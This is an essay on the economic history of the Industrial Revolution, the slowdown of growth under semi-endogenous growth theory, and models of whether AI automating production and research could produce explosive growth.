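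But the date doesn't show that trade was the cause, because much else was changing at the same time. Henry VIII had confiscated and sold the monasteries' land, skilled craftsmen were fleeing to England from religious persecution, and more people could read. The Netherlands is harder to explain by trade, because the Dutch had a trading economy and mostly lived in towns, yet after about 1680 their economy went through more than a century of relative stagnation.

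Land was a different kind of limit, because farming societies relied on plants for energy, and growing them took so much land. By 1850, England and Wales got 1,689 petajoules of energy a year from coal, about 79 times as much as they had got from firewood in 1560. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in production fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. Population growth therefore pushed wages down less, which helps explain why the Industrial Revolution eventually raised incomes as well as population.

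If they had not allowed for this change in the role of land, they would have estimated productivity growth of 16% per decade in the early nineteenth century instead of 5%. Much of what looks like faster technological progress was therefore an escape from the land constraint, which required coal that was cheap to dig as well as inventions.

### What was scarcer than people

A large population was not enough to start the Industrial Revolution. England had as many people in 1300 as in 1630 without lasting growth in productivity, and China and India had far larger populations than Britain but did not industrialise first. It is harder to test whether a large population was necessary, because there was only one first industrial revolution. In Jones's simulation, a world with the population of 25,000 BCE would have produced less than a hundredth as many ideas in the twentieth century, even with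 modern rewards for researchers. A large, connected population was probably necessary over thousands of years, but by 1600 several parts of the world had one.

Among the other possible limits, the evidence is best for skilled people's time. In Jones's figures, the number of researchers in the world rises about 22-fold between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Population growth contributes a factor of 1.8, and growth in the share of people doing research contributes a factor of 12, although that share is partly an assumption. Hanlon provides more direct evidence that invention became a profession during the Industrial Revolution, as engineers began to make a living from design work. In *The Rise of the Engineer*, a discussion of Hanlon's paper, Fouka notes that engineers filed more and better patents than other inventors. But the most talented inventors may have been the ones who became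 engineers, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of full-time work.

Schooling does not seem to have been scarce in this way at first. The early mills needed people with years of practical training, and formal education became important only later. Incentives are harder to judge. Because rewards and research time are the same number in Jones's model, the model can't be used to tell whether more people took up research because it paid better or for some other reason, such as a culture that admired invention. Growth had also probably begun before 1688, which weakens the case for better incentives after that date.

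Population growth still helped, because it enlarged both the pool of potential mechanics and engineers and the market for what they made. But the population changed too little between 1300 and 1700 to explain why English productivity began to grow. The loop from people to ideas explains the slow build-up before 1600 more convincingly than the acceleration that followed.

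## How good a precedent is the Industrial Revolution for growth under AI?

In July 2026 a group of economists warned that AI could cause an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organisers and has more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement, which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed in full, says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that the resulting change could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to steer AI towards complementing people.

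The statement gives no growth rate, so signing it commits nobody to growth of 30% a year. Some people who work on AI are more specific. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10–15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s (both cited in Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*).

Others draw different lessons from the same history. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the Industrial Revolution only to argue that growth accelerated once and could do so again. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the July statement by saying he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine. Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017) discusses a more reassuring argument, that the Industrial Revolution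 worked out well, so new machines are nothing to fear. It responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had warned that the adjustment was painful and could be again, and who later signed the 2026 statement.

People who cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI rely on three separate claims: that the growth rate can rise about tenfold and stay there, that a new technology can replace an input that had been holding the economy back, and that industrialisation transforms work and society. One can be true without the others. If machines took over most office work while growth rose from 2% to 3%, society would change enormously, but the rise in growth would be far less than tenfold.

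### Clancy's test of the tenfold jump

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, examines the claim about the size of the acceleration in growth. Output per person in Britain grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, roughly fifteen times as fast. This shortened the time it would take to double from about a thousand years to 68.

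People usually react with disbelief to forecasts of growth above 20% a year, and a common retort is that people in the 1700s would have wrongly dismissed modern growth too. Clancy thinks this retort is misleading. Ten times the old British average is only 0.7% a year, and years that good were already fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, while years with growth at ten times today's world average are much rarer.

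Some invented numbers show why. Suppose annual growth per person averaged 0.07%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points as harvests failed and recovered. If growth followed a bell curve, it would exceed 0.7% in about 42% of years. Now suppose the average is 2% and the standard deviation is 2 points. A year of 20% growth would be nine standard deviations above average, which would essentially never happen.

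Clancy then compares the rise in Britain's average growth rate with the usual year-to-year variation in growth. A rise of the same relative size today would take growth in the most advanced economies to about 2.8% a year.

The early jump may also have been easier because part of Britain's rise came from shrinking less in bad years. An economy that grows by 3% in half of all years and shrinks by 3% in the other half has no average growth. If it shrinks by only 1% in bad years and its good years stay the same, it averages 1% growth. An advanced economy has much less to gain from avoiding bad years. If it grows by 2.5% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 2.5% in the tenth, it averages 2%, and abolishing recessions would only raise that to 2.5%.

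### Is year-to-year variation the right yardstick?

What counts as a repeat of the British acceleration depends heavily on the measure used. The table applies three measures to an economy whose output per person now grows 2% a year.

| What stays the same as in Britain | New growth rate | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio, about 15 times | 29% | 2.7 |
| The increase, 0.95 percentage points | 3.0% | 24 |
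| The increase relative to yearly variation (Clancy) | 2.8% | 25 |

The ratio is sensitive to errors in the data because the starting rate is so close to zero. If the estimate of British output per person in 1252 were off by up to 15% in either direction, and the later figures were correct, the growth rate would have risen by a factor of between 9 and 29.

But Clancy's yardstick is odd too, because it depends on how much growth varies from year to year. If better economic policy halved the size of booms and recessions, the "equivalent" jump would shrink from about 0.8 percentage points to 0.4, even though AI would be just as capable. Harvests, wars and recessions cause much of the yearly variation, and there is no obvious reason it should limit how fast technology can improve. The 2.8% figure is a reasonable way to express how unusual the last acceleration was, but it isn't an upper limit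 on growth under AI.

The best reply to Clancy is that before industrialisation, even growth spurts lasting several decades gave way to long stagnation. At Clancy's rates, output per person rose by about a third in the four centuries after 1252, but by 90% in the 63 years after 1850. Someone in 1650 could have remembered plenty of years with 1% growth and still reasonably disbelieved that it would one day continue for generations, as it did.

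This reply supports the general warning against rejecting forecasts because they are hard to believe, but the growth they predict is still large. Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be after some number of years, and only then working out the growth rate. At 4.7% a year, income doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. At Britain's rate after 1850, a tenfold rise would have taken about 227 years.

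Clancy does not treat 2.8% as the most AI could achieve. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy thought AI would very likely speed up growth and gave explosive growth a 10–20% chance, while the other debater gave it 65%. Both had the same history to go on, so such a wide gap must come from different views of what AI will be able to do.

### How slowly Britain accelerated

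The standard estimates long showed British industrial output and income per person rising quickly from the late eighteenth century. From the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised them downwards. Cotton output grew very fast, but the industry was at first too small a part of the economy to raise total output much. In Harley's 1982 estimates, income per person grew by 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1815 and by 0.86% a year from 1815 to 1841. The whole fifteenfold rise in Clancy's comparison took about two centuries, measured between the two periods he compares.

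Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a sharper break, in which efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that English productivity began growing around 1600. But even 50 years is much longer than the decade or so in many AI forecasts.

Total output accelerated less than output per person. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, puts British growth in its strongest years at 2.3% a year, about the same as the 2.2% that the United States averaged between 2000 and 2025. Harley estimates that total income grew by 1.31% a year before 1815 and 2.33% afterwards, so the growth rate less than doubled. About 1.5 points of the later rate came from population growth. The famous fifteenfold rise is in output per person, whereas explosive growth is usually defined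 by total output. Britain's total output has never grown at anything near 30% a year for long.

The growth rate of world output did eventually rise tenfold, but by Davidson's dates that took five centuries. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* plots world output against its doubling time, and the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend, though AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a long acceleration, not a sudden break. Either way, it gives little support to the statement's "vastly shorter time frame", which needs evidence about AI itself.

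### Steam, electricity and computers

The acceleration was slow partly because important inventions took decades to affect productivity. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam had added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850, when high-pressure engines spread.

Electricity had a shorter delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, factory owners often replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory around the flow of work.

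In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, nearly 25 years after the first commercial microprocessor, and slowed again about a decade later.

Even after such delays, not every major technology has caused a lasting acceleration in growth. Halperin points out that American growth per person continued at 2% through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the web. An article in Discover magazine likewise credits the machines of the Industrial Revolution with speeding up growth by an order of magnitude, and later inventions with more modest effects. Choosing the Industrial Revolution as the precedent for AI therefore means choosing the case in which growth accelerated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash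 Kapoor instead group AI with electricity and the internet, and regard all three as capable of transforming society.

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. Korinek argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a common view among people working on AI that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would change the world very soon after it arrived. Moll and Imas also expect AI's abilities to improve explosively, but they think the economic effects will lag. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10–15 years, and they have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

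The history of electricity gives some support to both sides. Much of the delay came from working out how to reorganise production, which capable AI might help with. The rest came from waiting for old buildings and equipment to wear out before replacing them, which better software would not speed up.

### Replacing a scarce input

The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for the claim that technology can replace a scarce input. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, October 2026) presents evidence from the Napoleonic Wars, when more than 10% of England's male population served in the armed forces. Areas that lost more men to recruitment adopted more labour-saving machines. Because the army and navy may simply have recruited in places that were changing anyway, Voth and colleagues also used differences in how easily warships could reach the coast, which affected naval recruitment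 for reasons unrelated to local demand for machines. The result suggests that the shortage of workers caused areas to adopt the machines, and the effect appears to have been larger where mechanical skills were abundant.

This evidence supports Allen's argument that expensive labour encouraged mechanisation, which had looked doubtful because the textile mills opened in low-wage counties. However, it is about employers adopting machines, which is easier than inventing them.

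The replacement of land by coal is a larger example. In the data that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used, England's population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. If land had still been as important as before, rents should have soared, because the supply of land was fixed. They stayed nearly flat, as one would expect if the economy was coming to depend less on land.

If AI replaced labour to the same extent as coal replaced land, the effect could be larger, because labour is a larger part of the economy than land was. Figures in Trammell and Korinek imply that workers now receive about 62% of income, while Kremer considered one third a generous estimate for land's share in farming societies. But coal mostly had to replace land in one use, as a source of energy, whereas labour has thousands of uses. An AI that could write software would still leave the economy dependent on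 nurses and electricians.

### Wages and work

Britain's experience also shows that society can change drastically without explosive growth. Within a few generations, industrialisation moved much of the population into towns and factories, although total output never grew much faster than 2% a year. So the July statement could be right about the size of the upheaval even if AI could do no better than Clancy's 2.8%.

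Output per worker rose early in the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, according to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), which cites Allen. Wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century, when new technology was also creating more new kinds of work, such as engineering and operating telephones.

How far Britain's wage stagnation applies to AI depends on its cause. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of it to population growth. England's population rose by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, which in medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter, so steady wages were a sign of rising productivity. AI could have a similar effect by adding machine workers, though not by raising births, and Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants for this reason. In their models, wages can rise or fall, depending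 partly on how scarce natural resources are and which technologies improve fastest. The delay in British wage growth is a good reason to prepare for trouble, but it can't be used to predict what wages will do under AI.

### Machines that invent

The analogy fails most clearly on who does the inventing. The machines of the Industrial Revolution took over spinning, pumping and hauling, but people still designed the machines. A better steam engine could raise output and pay for more engineers, but people still had to raise and train those engineers, so L in the idea equation remained a number of people.

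Trammell and Korinek point out that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could automate all research, including the development of better AI. L would then include machines, which people can build much faster than they can raise children. In this respect, the Industrial Revolution may lead us to underestimate growth under AI. The older Malthusian loop between people and ideas is a closer parallel.

That parallel doesn't guarantee faster growth either. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might leave growth bounded, whereas machines that could replace workers throughout production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. British machines mostly did production work, but they still needed people to run them.

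## Why did growth stop accelerating in the twentieth century?

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) reports that output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year for 150 years. World population growth, by contrast, climbed to a little over 2% a year in 1963 and has since dropped below 1%. Under Kremer's simple model, income growth should have more than doubled since 1960 because population did, but income growth didn't rise.

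### How the demographic transition broke the loop

In a Malthusian economy with Kremer's numbers, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supported about 3% more people, some of whom made further improvements. The demographic transition ended this feedback. As countries grew richer, parents had fewer children than they could afford to feed, so better technology raised incomes instead of population. In the idea equation, a rise in technology (A) no longer increased the number of researchers (L).

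Slate Star Codex's *1960* says industrial economies lost a reliable way to turn money into researchers because they spend much of their money on machines such as tractors, which can't invent anything.

The transition also slowed growth in total output more directly. When population growth falls from 2% to 0.8%, total output grows 1.2 percentage points more slowly, even if income per person rises as fast as before.

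Slate Star Codex dates the end of the acceleration to about 1900 in Britain and about 1960 worldwide, while Davidson puts it at about 1880 in the leading economies. Birth rates fell first in rich countries, so the dates should differ somewhat, but Slate Star Codex says it estimated its dates by eye from graphs.

The demographic transition can't be the whole explanation. Population growth stopped accelerating, but the population kept growing, and the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Something must have offset the work of the extra researchers.

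### Jones's result

Jones's answer, in 1995, was that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which means that β is positive. The idea equation, divided by A, is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction, L^λ, then grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom, A^β, grows at βg. The growth rate of technology can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so βg = λn, and therefore

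g = λn/β

The growth of technology tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and growth speeds up.

The usual source for estimates of β and n in the formula is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes that paper's figures for the American economy as β = 3.1 if λ = 1, with research effort growing by 4.3% a year.

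| Yearly growth in researchers | Long-run growth of technology | Years for technology to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1.4% | 50 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 215 |
| 0% | 0% | no fixed time |

If λ is three quarters, their estimate of β is 2.4 and the figure in the first row becomes 1.3%, so the choice of λ makes little difference here.

With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero but never reaches it. Researchers keep having ideas, but each idea is a smaller percentage improvement than the last. If technology starts out growing at 1.4% a year, its growth rate halves in 23 years and falls to about 0.26% after a century. Technology is then 72% better than at the start, whereas steady growth at 1.4% would have made it four times as good.

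In this theory, the demographic transition kept n from rising, and because β was positive, steady growth in the number of researchers produced steady growth in technology. The acceleration would have ended even if birth rates had stayed high, because, as Slate Star Codex points out, women can have only so many children. If the population and the number of researchers both grew by 3% a year forever, growth in technology would settle at about 1% a year.

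Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory. Research causes growth, but a government can't permanently raise the growth rate by putting a larger share of its people into research. Doing so speeds growth up for a while, and then growth returns to λn/β, with technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. If growth in technology has jumped to 2% and its long-run rate is 1%, Jones calculates that it falls halfway back in 14 years with β = 3 and in 41 years with β = 1.

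### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so a budget that doubles only because wages have doubled doesn't count as more research effort.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This held from 1971 to about 2010, so chip density grew by a steady 35% a year. Meanwhile the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, as companies such as Intel and Samsung spent more and more. With β at zero and λ at one, density would have ended up growing 18 times as fast. It grew no faster, so each researcher was achieving an eighteenth as much as in the early 1970s. (Density improved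 so enormously over the period that this works out at a β of only about 0.2.)

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in the records of individual companies. For corn and soybeans, β was around 6 or 7. In the US economy as a whole, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has been level or falling since the 1930s. Research effort, meanwhile, has grown at 4.3% a year, a rate that increases it about twentyfold in 70 years.

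### Disputes over the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Philippon's finding that productivity rises by a constant amount each year is some reason to ask, because a constant amount is a shrinking percentage. But a β of 3 implies that ideas have become harder to find on either benchmark. A fixed number of researchers would add the same amount to technology every year if β were 1, but by this estimate each doubling of technology cuts the amount they add to a quarter of what it was.

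It is also hard to know which researchers to count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes Bloom and colleagues on why they had to drop the falling price of light as a case. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped to lower the price, and Bloom and colleagues could not work out how to add up the research behind them. Counting only a field's specialists can mislead too. When a field is new, their number grows very fast from a small base, which makes research productivity seem to collapse even if most of the useful ideas come from neighbouring fields.

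TFP is a doubtful measure of ideas because economists can't observe it directly. They calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for labour, capital and education, so a different estimate of the value of schooling changes the apparent stock of ideas.

The most serious problem is that the data hardly show whether researchers matter. Erdil and colleagues write that often no measure of research effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). American TFP is a difficult case because its growth rate barely changed while research effort rose steadily. Jones's theory implies this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if TFP grew for some unrelated reason and the researchers contributed nothing. The estimate of 3.1 therefore depends on the assumption that research drives productivity. The assumption is reasonable, since transistors and vaccines did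 come from research, but the economy-wide figures don't prove it.

Earlier estimates of β were mostly much lower. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several that range from −0.4 to about 1 when converted into β. Many came from studies that counted patents. A patent counts as one idea however little it raises productivity, so patents could keep pace with research while each one added less and less to growth. Both kinds of estimate can be right, but those based on productivity are more relevant to how fast incomes grow.

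### Where recent growth came from

Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of America's recent 2% growth to population and the rest to temporary changes. These changes overlapped or followed one another for so long that the growth rate looked permanent. The table gives Jones's breakdown since the 1950s.

| Source of growth in output per person | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
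| More education | 0.5 | Years available for study |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | No barriers left to remove |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Birth rates |

The first four add up to 1.7 points, or 85% of the total. The education figure comes from average schooling, which rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or a little less than one year per decade. An extra year of schooling typically raises earnings by 5–7%. The share of the population that works rose from around 55% in 1950 to 62%, mostly because more women took jobs.

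Talent came to be better used largely because discrimination declined. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, who later sat on the Supreme Court. She graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010.

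Some of these figures are guesses. Jones describes the 0.3 points for talent as pencilled in, and cites another study in which the allocation of resources within American manufacturing got worse. The split between population growth and the growing share of researchers is also partly an assumption. Ideas contributed about 1 point a year, and Jones takes λ/β to be one third. Labour force growth of 1% therefore explains a third of a point, and the growing share of researchers explains the rest. If λ/β were one half, each would contribute half a point. Population would then account for a quarter of growth, and three quarters would still come from sources that run out.

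The accounting doesn't explain why growth was so steady. Schooling, women's employment and research all rose at different times and for different reasons, and nothing in the theory requires their contributions to add up to the same 2% decade after decade. The steadiness may be a coincidence, or the theory may be incomplete.

The temporary sources of growth appear to be running down. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of schooling, and those born later seem to have got slightly less. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 but by only 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. Growth slowed similarly across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With China and Russia included, the number of researchers grew almost as fast after 2003 (3.0% a year) as it did from 1991 to 2003 (3.2%). How much this offsets the slowdown elsewhere depends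 on how many Chinese researchers are discovering new things and how many are catching up with what others already know.

If population growth of 1% a year were the only source of income growth left, incomes would take more than 200 years to double, compared with 35 now.

### If population shrinks

Population may stop growing. Women need to have about 2.1 children on average to keep it constant. In 2015–2020 the world average was still 2.5, but it was 2.2 in India, 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in rich countries as a whole, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

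In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) considers what would happen if the number of people having ideas fell by 1% a year forever. Each year's researchers would do 99% as much work as the previous year's, so all future research would add up to about 100 years of work at today's rate. A constant population would pass that total after a century. Because the shrinking population could never exceed it, technology would approach a ceiling. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards level off while the population gradually disappears.

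If technology is growing by 1% a year at the start, λ = 1 and β = 3, income per person levels off about 60% above today's level. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the figure is about 90%, and even if ideas don't get harder to find at all (β = 0), it is 170%. When the population is declining, the disputed value of β therefore affects how rich people eventually become, but not whether growth ends. Whether the population is declining or constant matters more, because with a constant population income rises without limit, though ever more slowly.

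The economist Samuel Kortum, whose own work is in this tradition, was less troubled. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), a talk on Jones's paper, he doubted whether it mattered if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than people today. Jones's result also depends on the population decline never reversing. Jones mentions that groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, could come to make up more of the population and raise the average birth rate again. Forecasts of birth rates centuries from now are very unreliable, so the Empty Planet result is more useful as a demonstration of how much the models depend on population than as a prediction.

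### Growth without more people

Some economists think steady growth doesn't need a growing population. In fully endogenous growth theory, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. The obvious objection is that the number of researchers rose greatly but growth didn't speed up. In the late 1990s, Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young answered that a larger economy also has more products to improve. If 100 researchers work on ten products, and later 1,000 work on a hundred, each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate.

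*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) describes two studies that support β near zero. Ang and Madsen estimated a β of about 0.02 from data on 26 countries between 1870 and 2010, with the growing variety of products absorbing the extra research. Klüppel and Knott found a slightly negative β, meaning that earlier ideas made new ones a little easier to find. Klüppel and Knott agreed that research productivity had fallen in the United States, but suspected that companies had got worse at organising research and had left too much of it to universities.

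Jones says that he wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* with Bloom and the others largely to test the product theory, which is why they studied single technologies. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold while their rate of improvement stayed the same. This is strong evidence against constant research productivity within each product, at least for the technologies they examined. The theory also requires the number of products to grow at exactly the same rate as research.

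Researchers could also become more skilled instead of more numerous. Better schooling provides a one-time improvement, but Jones argues that it can't keep raising skill indefinitely. For skill to grow exponentially, a child whose parents had twice as much education as another child's parents would have to learn twice as much in each hour at school, and there is almost no evidence of that.

A more practical objection to the claim that people are scarce is that much talent goes unused. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth for a century. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could also rise three- to sevenfold. With λ/β at one third, this increase would eventually raise incomes by 44–91%. If half the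 effect came within a century, it would add 0.2–0.4 points a year. Together, these gains would replace less than half of the 1.7 points that Jones expects to disappear, and they would also be temporary.

### Slower growth for other reasons

Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900. Productivity growth then slowed in the 1970s, possibly for a different reason. In Italy and Spain, for example, total factor productivity fell for two decades. Jones concludes that labour and capital were going to the wrong firms, since the two countries are very unlikely to have lost knowledge.

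Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms over four decades and found that the number of patents per unit of research had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right that ideas are getting harder to find, the economy needs the many new researchers AI could supply, but if the obstacle lies elsewhere, more researchers may not help much.

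Patents are a weak basis for rejecting the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Changes in patent law can raise the number of patents without any change in research, as Erdil and colleagues warn, although the steady link between patents and productivity suggests that patents haven't become worthless. The patent finding also covers only the past four decades, so it may help explain the recent slowdown but not why growth stopped accelerating a century ago. Jones's combination of a broken population loop and diminishing returns remains the best available explanation for that earlier change, even though the size of β is uncertain and the steady 2% growth rate is still a puzzle.

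## Could automating work and research restart the acceleration?

The demographic transition broke the loop between people and ideas, because higher output no longer led to more people. But higher output can still pay for more machines. If machines could do people's work, including research, the economy could again turn extra output into extra workers, which would restore the loop.

Economies have been buying more machines for over two centuries without this happening, because most machines need people to work with them. A farm with one driver gains a great deal from its first tractor and almost nothing from its third. A machine that also replaces the driver avoids this limit. In a Malthusian economy, the additional people consumed the additional output. With machines, some of the output would go to powering and replacing them, but people already alive would receive the rest, so output per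 person could rise almost as fast as total output.

How much growth would speed up depends on whether machines take over production (making goods and services), research, or both.

### Automating production

Trammell and Korinek start with the extreme case in which a machine can do everything a worker can. Machines then build more machines, and their number grows at the rate

growth rate of machines = (share of output invested × new machines one machine can build in a year) − share that wears out

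Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output in machines, 10% of machines wear out each year, and one machine can build one new machine a year. The number of machines then grows by 10% a year, even without new ideas. If better technology doubles what each machine can build, growth rises to 30%, and a second doubling raises it to 70%. Human workers soon produce a negligible part of output, so output grows about as fast as the number of machines.

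Natural resources would slow this down, because machines can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. In their model, a 1% improvement in technology currently raises output by about 1.5%, once the economy has invested some of the gain in equipment. If machines could do all production work and resources received 5% of income, the same improvement would eventually raise output by 20%. Technology that improved by 1.5% a year would then produce growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

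Machines that can do all work could be too expensive at first and still replace workers later, if wages rise. If a machine costs $100,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns $60,000, nobody will buy it. But if wages rise by 2% a year and the machine's cost stays the same, it becomes worth buying after 26 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually if it is possible at any price, whether or not AI is about to improve quickly.

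Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for output to grow by more than 30% a year with no improvement in technology. The cost of an AI system that does one person's work must be below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Using the chip prices of the time and one estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at about $15,000 too, so their central estimate was right at the limit. With a brain estimate ten times higher, the cost would be $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices had been halving about every two and a half years, however, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robots, and an industrial robot cost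 around $100,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an objection to counting AI workers as extra people. If the world's population doubled, the new people would want the same food and housing as everyone else, so the economy could produce more of what it already makes. Doubling the number of AI workers would instead leave the same number of humans to find a use for twice as much output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output enormously without new technology. That seems right for a first large increase in output but is less clear for the many further doublings that explosive growth would bring. They accept that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI did not also speed up research.

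### Automating research alone

Suppose instead that machines take over research while production still needs people. Output then rises in proportion to technology, A, and so does the number of machine researchers that the economy can afford. Putting A in place of L in the idea equation gives

growth rate of A is proportional to A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply that λ is about a third of β for the whole economy. Better technology would allow more machine researchers, but the difficulty of finding ideas would grow faster than the number of machines. Without population growth, technology would still improve more and more slowly.

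With a growing population, automating research raises the long-run growth rate from n × λ/β to n × λ/(β−λ), where n is the rate of population growth. If λ/β is one third and population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises by 50%, but only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate it would grow 64-fold in five years. A lasting 64-fold increase in research effort would, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, eventually make technology almost four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If most of that gain came within two decades, growth would accelerate dramatically,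 then slow again. The extra research could also lead to machines that do production work, in which case the acceleration could last.

The values of λ and β that economists measured with human researchers may also be wrong for machines. Human brains are separate and exchange information slowly, but developers can build one larger AI system instead of many small ones, so extra research effort might involve less duplication. Developers can also copy their best system, whereas a society that expands research has to hire less able researchers. After allowing for this fall in ability, one study that Trammell and Korinek cite puts λ/β at about 0.6, which is still below the 1 needed for acceleration.

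But some research may have to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. λ could then be close to zero, and even many extra researchers would make little difference. The historical data can't exclude this, because Bloom and colleagues could estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If both are close to zero, research has a maximum speed, and automation would only help the economy approach it.

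### When growth becomes infinite on paper

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (who proposed the idea equation) distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as population does in Kremer's equation. Automating all production while technology keeps improving causes a Type I explosion. When λ = 1, automating all research causes a Type II explosion if β is below one.

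The basic mathematics is simple. If the growth rate of A is proportional to A^c, with c above zero, then A becomes infinite after

1 / (c × current growth rate) years

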